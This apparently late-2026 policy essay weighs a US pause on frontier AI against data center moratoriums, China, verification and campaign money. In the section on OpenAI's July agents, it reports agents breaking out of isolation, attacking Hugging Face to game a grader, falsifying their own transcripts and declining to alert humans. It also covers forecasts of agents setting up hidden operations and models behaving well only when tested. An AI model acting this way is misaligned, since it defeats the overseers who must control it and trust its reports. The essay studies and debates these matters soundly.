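In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of refusing to take AI seriously. His article in Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, describes two beliefs that support each other. One is that language models only predict the next word and so can't understand anything. The writer Cory Doctorow calls them a "spicy autocomplete machine". The other is that the excitement about AI is a sales trick, as the title of linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna's 2025 book, *The AI Con*, suggests. If that is right, a chief executive who warns that AI could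 end the world is mostly advertising how powerful it is.

Kagan-Kans thought some of this suspicion was fair. The technology industry had spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has discussed advanced AI with left-leaning academics for decades, told him that newcomers can't see why people would build something they expected to destroy the world. But Kagan-Kans argued that calling a model "autocomplete" describes how it works and gives little idea of what it can do. He compared dismissing AI on those grounds to dismissing global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. He also found left-of-center politicians more alert than the intellectuals, partly because the politicians kept hearing from worried voters.

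The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026), pointing to polls, local campaigns against data centers, and the actors' and screenwriters' strikes. He wondered whether critics called the left ignorant because they wanted to change the terms of the debate. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Merchant accepted that AI can write decent code. But according to the website Aftermath, he thinks most of the talk about AI's great importance serves as advertising.

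Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She argued that it doesn't matter politically whether human-level AI is close, because the technology is already changing society and the left needs a program for it. That is sensible advice for someone campaigning on surveillance or layoffs, but not for supporters of a pause on frontier models. A pause would require large sacrifices now to prevent something that hasn't happened, so its supporters have to persuade people that the danger is real.

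Organizers were arguing instead about whether to take control of AI or abolish it. At Take Back Tech in Atlanta in April, which more than 550 people attended (Mendez, 2026), ten speakers debated the motion "Our movements must seize control of AI", according to Feedbagel's *Take Back Tech 2026*. Jackson's *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (2026) reported that some wanted a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, while others thought the technology was imperial beyond repair. Organizers staged the debate again on September 5, two days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and Socialism 2026's *How the left takes on AI will determine the future* (2026) still presented the choice as control or abolition.

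At Netroots Nation, a large progressive conference held in Philadelphia in June, people mainly disagreed about whether campaigns should use AI. In one workshop that Jackson attended, about half the participants said they used it regularly, and about as many said it caused more problems than it solved. Protesters interrupted a display of new tools with signs such as "AI don't vote". The objections he lists concern copyright, the environment, labor and Silicon Valley's move to the right, and he doesn't mention superintelligence or a pause. One reporter can't hear every conversation at a conference of thousands, but if progressives were about to demand a pause, they would probably have talked about it more.

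An abolitionist might vote for a pause as a first step but would be disappointed, because the chatbots they object to would stay in use.

The skeptics' point about marketing is also weaker than it looks, because a warning can help a company and still be true. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, so they had reason to make their products sound powerful. But telling investors "we may not be able to control this" is a strange way to do that, since it invites regulation and lawsuits. The companies' motives can't settle whether the danger is real, and what their systems do is better evidence.

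### What OpenAI's agents did in July

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack and meant to keep them isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

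The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, not to find the answers, which they already knew how to produce. They believed the grader would also check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had not switched that check on. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained some small falsification. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* adds that the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

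The agents' attack is strong evidence against the idea that such systems are too simple to be dangerous. Whether or not the agents understood anything, they divided a complicated task among hundreds of participants and hid some of what they were doing. The attack is weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power, because the agents' main aim was to pass a test and they had no evident plan beyond it.

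Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more pessimistic. In a personal essay that Platformer quotes, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried most that agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and recruit later, more capable models to it. This is her own judgment, not a finding of the joint report. It depends on agents becoming more ambitious as well as more capable, and one incident can't show whether they will.

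The investigation had limits, and the full story could be worse than the one the researchers told. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI to analyze it, and they couldn't rule out that the AI had misled them. They also didn't examine what happened after July 13, when agents went on to compromise some of OpenAI's own computers.

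Casar led dozens of lawmakers in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's accidents. He complained that the executives had left most of his questions unanswered, Common Dreams reported.

A pause that began in June would have left OpenAI free to run the same test with the same models, because it had already trained them and one was for internal use. Stricter rules on testing might have prevented the attack. The case for a pause is that the next models would be better at such attacks, and that stronger security may not contain them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents grew more capable.

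### Coxon's resignation and the officials who answered

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 reached far more people than METR's report. His posts reached more than 100 million overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon, who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, and denied that this was a "marketing stunt".

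He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

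The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He thought the company was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

These statements are strong evidence against the theory that the warnings are only marketing. Coxon left the industry, and Hubinger admitted that his employer lacked a solution. But sincere people can still be wrong, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among scientists with no connection to it.

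Beeton counts 22 officials who answered Coxon within a day: two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives. The tally comes from an X user named Michael Adams and may have missed some. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had joined the same bill.

A politician risks almost nothing by replying on X, and most of the proposals that followed would have left companies free to train stronger models. But the replies do show that Democrats no longer thought it embarrassing to talk about human extinction. In August, many of the same people had avoided the subject when Axios asked.

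By late November, the evidence had grown, but Democrats still drew different conclusions from it. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios of doubts that future models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the Democratic responses, and only Sanders asked for a pause. Senator Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now", Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress must act.

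### If China keeps going

The most common objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay there. If he is right, the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead. A country that is 12 months ahead could stop for nine months and still be in front, but an 18-month pause would put it six months behind unless its rivals also slowed down.

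Chinese developers might slow down somewhat during an American pause, because they would have no new American models to imitate. Following seems easier than leading. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. But Chinese developers could still do their own research, and nobody knows how much of their speed depends on American work.

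Whether falling behind would make the world more dangerous depends on which danger one fears. If a year of frontier development carried a 2 percent risk of a catastrophic accident, with 1.2 points coming from American laboratories and 0.8 from Chinese ones, an American pause would remove the 1.2 points. The pause would make an accident more likely only if it led the Chinese laboratories' risk to rise from 0.8 to over 2 percent. A pause by one country can therefore be worthwhile for someone who mainly fears accidents. But if the fear is that China's government will use powerful AI to dominate others, the same pause could do harm even without an accident.

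Murphy doubts that an American victory would protect American values. After a trip to Silicon Valley, he wrote in an essay his office sent to Axios that he "could divine very few 'American values'" guiding the work there. An American victory is worth less if the companies' values are no better than those of their Chinese rivals. Murphy still opposes stopping the research, so he accepts part of the reply to the China objection but not the pause.

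Sanders's more direct answer is for Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. The reasoning is the same as for nuclear arms control, where two governments that distrust each other can both gain by limiting a weapon that threatens them both. An agreement would work only if China's leaders also believe they could lose control of AI. They have less reason to believe this while American companies race ahead, which is an argument for the United States to stop first. But if the United States had already stopped, it would have less to offer China in return for an agreement.

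Other Democrats would seek an international agreement first. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards" agreed with China. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter urging Trump to lead "a coordinated international effort" on a global framework (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Neither proposal requires American companies to pause during the talks. Both depend on Trump, who has denounced global control of AI as a "globalist scheme", so they may not advance before 2029.

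The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants "a more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar bill, has a similar preference. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, wrote in early September that Trump and Xi should reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the reckless competition, Roll Call reported. People who share Sanders's fears can reasonably think a pause in one country is the wrong first step.

### Catching a hidden training run

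Steinhauser used the word "verifiable," but Democrats have said very little about how to verify a pause. Past arms control treaties show why verification matters. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons program for years after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and both countries destroyed the missiles it covered.

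AI falls somewhere between the two. A large data center is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling, but it is much harder to see what its chips are doing. During a pause, companies would still run existing models for their customers, so an inspector would find busy computers whether or not a company was training a forbidden model. Under the Sanders–Casar threshold, 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run in about a month. A company that owned a million would need only 1 percent of them.

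Inspectors could ask for records of what each chip had done, but they would need to know the records were genuine. The July agents' attempts to falsify their own transcripts are a reason for concern, although faking the records of an entire training run would be different and probably harder. Location checks on chips, which Bill Foster has proposed, would show where the chips are but not what they are computing.

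Cheating on a pause would be riskier inside the United States than in China. A secret training run needs many engineers, who could face prison under the Sanders–Casar bill. Coxon and others have shown that AI researchers will speak out against their employers. A Chinese engineer who did the same would take a much greater risk. An American pause could therefore be fairly easy to enforce long before anyone knew how to verify one abroad.

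Casar's answer to people who prefer voluntary commitments is that no other industry works that way. A better argument was already available, because Anthropic had removed its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) noted the removal the day after Coxon resigned. Only Congress could repeal a pause law, so a company couldn't withdraw from it when it became inconvenient, as it can with a promise.

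### The cost of waiting

A pause would delay whatever good the next models might do. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave existing models and specialized medical tools in use, but if better general models would have found new treatments sooner, some patients would die waiting for those treatments.

How much that matters depends mostly on the size of the danger. If the chance of human extinction is 10 percent, as Hubinger estimates, and a year's pause would lower it by a hundredth, to 9.9 percent, the pause would save an average of eight million of the eight billion people alive. It would clearly be worth it even if the delayed models would have saved two million people that year. But if the chance of extinction is one in 10,000, lowering it by a hundredth would save only 8,000 lives on average, and the pause would be a terrible mistake. A Democrat who objects to losing a year of medical progress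 may therefore really disagree with Sanders about how large the danger is.

In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a good reason to give something up for protection against a small chance of disaster, but it doesn't establish how much to give up or that a pause would provide the protection.

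### "But then what?"

Rahm Emanuel told Axios that what matters is how people use the time during a pause. That is the hardest question for supporters of a pause. He was thinking of energy, but the question applies even better to frontier models. If companies resume after a year with the same methods, knowing no more than before, the pause will have postponed the danger without reducing it.

A pause could make the restart more abrupt, because companies could keep building data centers in the meantime. If the computing available for the largest training runs doubled every six months, companies that stopped for 18 months could resume with runs eight times as large, skipping the smaller steps that might have given them warning. A regulator could prevent this by writing a rule that raises the permitted size gradually.

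The Sanders–Casar bill would use the time to set up a department and write safety rules, but it is less of a plan for the science. A department can require companies to prove that they control their models without knowing how anyone could prove it. Researchers would have to work that out, and they could do much of the work on existing models. The July transcripts alone contain more examples of agents cooperating and deceiving than three people could read. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told an X user that no laboratory had a robust solution. He wanted the industry to slow down so that everyone would have "more time and breathing room" to find one.

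Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence can support either side. It is a strong reason not to build superintelligence yet. But if nobody knows what the solution looks like, nobody can say whether finding it will take one year or 30. A pause of fixed length might end before the research is done, and one that lasts until researchers succeed might never end. Supporters need to decide which they want. So far, the bill leaves that choice to rules from a department that hasn't been created.

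### The companies offer to slow down

In July, nearly 1,400 technology employees signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In August, OpenAI temporarily paused some training. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time.

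Anthropic's delay has a real but small effect, because smaller-scale research continues and competitors have not stopped. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's proposal could have a larger effect, because a limit that required proof of safety would work as a pause for any company that couldn't provide it. But the limit needs a reliable measure of a model's ability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected within days that companies could easily game that measure.

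Democrats have had little time to respond, but their reactions to earlier offers suggest how they will divide. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted their own safety pledges back at them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). He treats each admission as a reason for a law. Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) reported that when Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, some lawmakers instead demanded liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Hakeem Jeffries and Kamala Harris used the industry's support for a slowdown to justify their own calls for one.

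According to Platformer, investors complained that the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to try to use regulation against their competitors. Many anti-monopoly Democrats would find that plausible. But a company that wants to protect its lead might still be right that its models are dangerous.

The November announcements did not satisfy Sanders. Within days, he said on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency and again asked for a law to pause advanced AI. His bill had not moved since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and he plans to bring it back in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

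### Evidence that could settle the argument

Cotra has made a testable forecast about the danger. In late August, she expected that within about six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. By the end of February 2027, outside testers could test this in a controlled experiment, with a company's real monitoring in place and no connection to the internet. If the agents succeeded and kept going after staff tried to remove them, the warnings would be very hard to dismiss as hype. If they repeatedly failed, or never tried unless someone told them to, her forecast would look too pessimistic.

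A single success or failure wouldn't be enough, because a capable model might behave well when it recognizes a test. It would be more reassuring if several generations of stronger models worked for long periods under independent monitoring without hiding their actions. Researchers would also need a way to detect deception that worked on models they had secretly trained to deceive. If that method then found no deception, Democrats who prefer ordinary regulation would have a much stronger case.

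The objections to a pause need different evidence. To test cheaply whether a pause could be verified, governments could ask a company to hide a training run in a working data center, then send inspectors to find it. If the inspectors usually succeeded, Khanna's agreement with China would become much more practical; otherwise, an international pause would depend on trust.

China's response is harder to test in advance. A six-week delay at one company is too short to reveal much. A joint halt of several months by all the leading American companies would show whether Chinese developers sped up, slowed down or agreed to talk, but it would itself be close to the pause under debate.

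Emanuel's question may be the easiest to study now. Laboratories could give their safety researchers a year to work with a fixed set of existing models, then test whether any method they find for preventing deception also works on the next, more capable model. If one did, a pause would have a purpose and perhaps a rough timetable. If such methods kept failing on new models, a short pause would achieve little, and its supporters would have to argue for a much longer one.

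## Why data center moratoriums spread faster than a model pause

In December 2025, when Sanders first called for a national halt to data center construction, most Democrats willing to answer rejected the idea, according to Axios. Seven months later, New York stopped issuing state environmental permits for its largest data center projects. By August 2026, candidates of both parties wanted other states to pause construction too, but no leading presidential hopeful would endorse a pause on frontier models.

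### From Sanders's call to a House bill

Food & Water Watch proposed a national moratorium two months before Sanders did. Mitch Jones, who runs the group's policy and legal work, recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed it "out of hand". In early December, about 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium, but Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*, found no lawmakers willing to back it. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington thought the groups should ask for more renewable energy instead. Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Ron Wyden of Oregon shared some of the groups' concerns but would not endorse a freeze.

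Sanders endorsed a data center moratorium on December 16, probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). Representatives Ilhan Omar of Minnesota and Rashida Tlaib soon agreed with him. Business Insider's *Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026) reported that Brian Schatz didn't want a moratorium, though he thought Sanders was right about the risks, and that Ocasio-Cortez was still undecided in January. By March 10, Maxwell Frost of Florida and Pramila Jayapal also supported the idea, but it remained unpopular in both parties, according to Portuondo's *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (2026).

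Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium bill in late June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office, lists nine cosponsors, including Tlaib, Dan Goldman of New York and Terri Sewell of Alabama. Counting Ocasio-Cortez, the bill had ten sponsors, fewer than one in twenty House Democrats. Omar, Frost, Jayapal and Casar were not on the list.

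The moratorium did not spread especially fast in Congress. Twelve weeks after Sanders called for it, about four House members supported it. Thirteen weeks after he announced the pause bill, the pause had the support of Casar and of Abdul El-Sayed, who was about to join the Senate. A fair comparison has to account for the moratorium being older.

Data center moratoriums have outpaced a model pause mostly outside Washington. Towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans since August 2025, months before Sanders called for a moratorium. At least 11 states were considering bans by March, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article republished by Sanders's office. Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat,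 vetoed it.

### New York's one-year pause

New York's moratorium is an executive order, separate from the legislature's Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop new permits for a year. Lawmakers passed the bill on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reported. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year limit a compromise because advocates had wanted three years, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

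Kathy Hochul had said that localities should decide, and had promoted AI as a tool for research and government. On July 14, she left the bill unsigned and issued Executive Order No. 62, which stops the state's environmental agency from granting discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 homes. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

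The order allows the more than 130 data centers already operating in New York to continue. It also allows projects whose state applications were complete by July 14, projects that need only local approval, and projects below 50 megawatts. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt too. This exemption covers Empire AI, a research computing consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

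The legislature's bill is much stricter, with a threshold of 20 megawatts and an exemption only for public research data centers. It would also add permanent rules, including separate electricity and water rates for data centers, community benefits paid for by developers, and union-scale wages, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation after Hochul executive* (2026). Assemblymember Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill, wondered why Hochul didn't "just sign our bill". One of her aides explained on a press call, "Frankly, the bill is complicated," according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

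State senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, worked on the order with Governor Hochul's office and appeared at the signing. She told Axios that she was "really supportive" because the state needed to act quickly (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). The two agreed to freeze the largest projects and postponed their disagreement about everything else. Hochul, who was running for re-election, could act before November without accepting the permanent rules, and Gonzalez gave up nothing because her bill could still become law.

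Gonzalez then toured conservative parts of the state to press Hochul to sign the bill, and about 200 people rallied for it in Lansing, near Ithaca (*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). Hochul still had not decided on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The law firm Hodgson Russ expected her to veto the bill by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). Mills and Curi found that New York was still the only state with a moratorium at the end of October.

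### How far other politicians moved

Several prominent Democrats changed their positions within a year, though by very different amounts.

| Politician | Earlier position | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Shapiro | Promised to win the "battle for AI supremacy" | His administration attacked "irresponsible" data centers |
| JB Pritzker | Supported tax breaks for data centers | Revoked the tax breaks |
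| Kathy Hochul | Left the decision to localities | Paused state permits for the largest projects |
| Ro Khanna | Had not backed a construction pause | Backed one in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Undecided about a moratorium | Led the House bill for a national one |

Shapiro and Pritzker became tougher on developers but did not stop them. Mark Kelly would let communities refuse a data center, which would halt construction only where residents object. Khanna chose three states where, he told Axios, data centers "have been shoved down the throats of communities". All three are also presidential battlegrounds. Gretchen Whitmer and Gavin Newsom still favored building data centers in July, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

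Candidates in the 2026 elections often went further on data centers than the presidential hopefuls. Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a "conditional moratorium". Mike Rogers, the Republican who lost the Michigan Senate race to El-Sayed, supported a one-year halt. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, went further than Shapiro and wanted a "pause". Even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, proposed banning new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods.

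Local opposition to data centers helps explain why moratoriums on them have spread faster than a model pause. A Fox News poll in the summer of 2026 found that 70 percent of voters opposed building an AI data center in their community. Gallup's figure in May was nearly three-fourths, including more than 60 percent of Republicans, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Both questions were about nearby construction, and some people who oppose a data center near them may accept one elsewhere, so the polls probably overstate support for a national moratorium. Neither measured views on training frontier models.

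### Why a data center is easier to stop than a model

A data center has effects that people can see. It takes up land, uses water and may raise electricity bills. Gonzalez said that proposed projects in New York would need more than 9,000 megawatts, which she put at about a third of the state's use. Residents can go to a hearing about a particular site, and hundreds spoke at a planning meeting on a data center in Tonawanda, near Buffalo. A training run might take place in a building that has stood for years, which leaves residents no new project to oppose, and the public may learn about it only when the company releases the model.

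Governments can also stop construction with powers they already have. A developer may need approvals for zoning, water, air pollution and a grid connection, so an official can block a project by withholding one of them. Hochul needed only her signature. Companies don't need a permit for a training run, so Congress would have to pass a new law to pause frontier training.

Opponents of data centers were organized before national politicians took an interest. Jones told Davidson that groups working directly with communities were the most willing to join the call for a national moratorium. These groups had members, lawyers and local fights already under way. Conservatives organized too. Axios reported that Humans First, a group chaired by a longtime Tea Party figure, held protests against data centers.

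A moratorium also benefits residents who don't believe in superintelligence. Even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, they avoid the noise and higher bills. People who think AI is mostly hype may have even more reason to object, since they see little sense in straining the grid for a product that doesn't work. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control gets much less from a model pause, perhaps only extra time to adapt.

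The most important difference, though, is that a local moratorium can work even if nowhere else adopts one. If a county keeps out a data center with gas turbines, its air stays cleaner whatever other counties do. But a county ban on frontier training would make residents almost no safer, because a dangerous model trained elsewhere could still harm them.

The prospect of development moving elsewhere helps data center moratoriums spread but makes a model pause harder to win. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund warned that separate local rules could shift development from one municipality to another. When one town refuses a data center, the next town on the developer's list has a reason to pass its own ban quickly. For frontier models, the main argument against pausing first is the fear that development will move to China.

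Politicians can also easily narrow a moratorium until they agree on it. New York shortened its moratorium from three years to one, then raised the size threshold from 20 megawatts to 50. Arizona's three-year moratorium, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June, is narrower still and applies only to new sales tax breaks for data centers. Not all the Democrats who backed these versions had agreed to stop building data centers.

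### How much a moratorium would slow frontier AI

New York's order will hardly affect frontier AI. Data centers in the New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. Companies are planning as many as 1,500 new data centers around the country, so a developer that can't get a permit in New York has many other places to build. Large data centers also take a year or more to build, so the models released during a one-year pause will mostly come from facilities that already exist.

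Even the size limit leaves room for serious training. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A site just under 50 megawatts could then run about 33,000 chips. If each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the site would reach the $10^{25}$ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{33{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 760{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

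Under the 20-megawatt limit in Gonzalez's bill, the same run would take about three weeks. Neither limit would stop a company from training a model that the pause would forbid.

The national bill would do much more. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban upgrading existing AI data centers as well as building new ones, and half-finished projects would have to stop. The ban covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", even if it is smaller than 20 megawatts. To deter companies from moving abroad, the bill would also prohibit exporting chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean nearly every country. Chinese companies could still build data centers with Chinese chips.

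Under a data center moratorium, American companies could keep improving their models for a while with the computers they have. Suppose a company uses a fifth of its computing for its largest training run. By serving fewer customers, it could raise that share to four-fifths and make the run four times as large. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years the company could do the equivalent of 36 times today's largest run. Without the moratorium, if its largest runs doubled in size every six months and methods improved at the same rate, it could do the equivalent of 144 times.

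| | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without a moratorium | 144 times | 1,728 times |
| Gain under a national moratorium | 36 times | 108 times |
| Delay | About 7 months | About 13 months |

These figures depend on invented growth rates. The moratorium could constrain AI development sooner than the table suggests, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading." If the term covers replacing worn-out chips with faster ones, companies could keep adding computing power without adding a building.

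A national data center moratorium would slow frontier AI considerably if it lasted for several years. But it would do very little about models that are almost finished, which worry many of the people who want a pause.

### A first step or a substitute?

Sanders has treated the moratorium as a first step. When he proposed it in December, his reasons included jobs and children's development, according to Davidson. By March, his bill also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". It also quoted statements from Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that they would support slowing or pausing if others did the same. In September, he introduced the pause itself. Food & Water Watch also began with data centers and now campaigns for the pause.

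The moratorium bill could lead to stricter control of AI, because construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and protecting workers, consumers and the environment. Companies that wanted to build would then have a strong reason to accept licensing, though not a pause. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already written in December that Sanders's proposal was "about stopping progress completely".

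Most other supporters of a data center moratorium have not joined Sanders in backing a model pause. In August, Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna were the only presidential hopefuls who supported any kind of data center pause, and neither would endorse stopping the technology. The announcement of Ocasio-Cortez's House bill mentions the "existential harm" of AI, but the examples she gave were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Sanders was initially the only politician whose name was on both the data center bill and the model pause bill.

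Hochul is an even clearer case. She weakened New York's AI safety law in 2025. The next summer, she stopped permits for large data centers and said at the signing that "no one can accuse New York of fearing innovation". This way, she could satisfy voters who were angry about AI without restricting any AI models.

A data center moratorium can reduce demand for a model pause only among people who wanted a pause. The residents of Tonawanda objected to a data center, and they probably would have done so even if nobody had ever proposed a pause. The moratorium is more likely to reduce demand among groups that worry about frontier models. National Nurses United told Congress that the moratorium would pause AI development, and members who believe that have less reason to ask for another bill.

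The evidence so far suggests that most politicians treat a data center moratorium as a substitute for a model pause, while Sanders and a few advocacy groups treat it as a first step toward one. The local grievances may also be fairly easy to settle. In July, Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey signed three laws to protect households from data centers' effects on their bills, and an environmental lawyer's group cited them as an example for Hochul in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). If more states make data centers cover their own costs, some residents will drop their opposition, and Sanders will have to persuade the rest that the models are dangerous too.

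## Campaign money, voters and the price of backing a pause

Democrats who believe frontier models are dangerous may still have two electoral reasons to avoid backing a pause. AI investors might pay for attacks on anyone who supports one, and voters who like the idea might not care enough about it to make up for the attacks. The 2026 elections tested both concerns, but mostly in races involving candidates who had asked for much less than a pause.

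### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money went through *super PACs*, campaign groups that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, Gage found.

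A rival network, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm $40 million on the condition that none of it go to elections, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees personally gave to the network's super PACs. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other money on campaigns.

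Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and they adapt their message to the audience. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, the network promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Two newer groups mostly helped Democrats. Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The Guardrails Alliance, whose stated goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", is backed by AI workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. One of these backers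 is the union whose president called for a pause in December.

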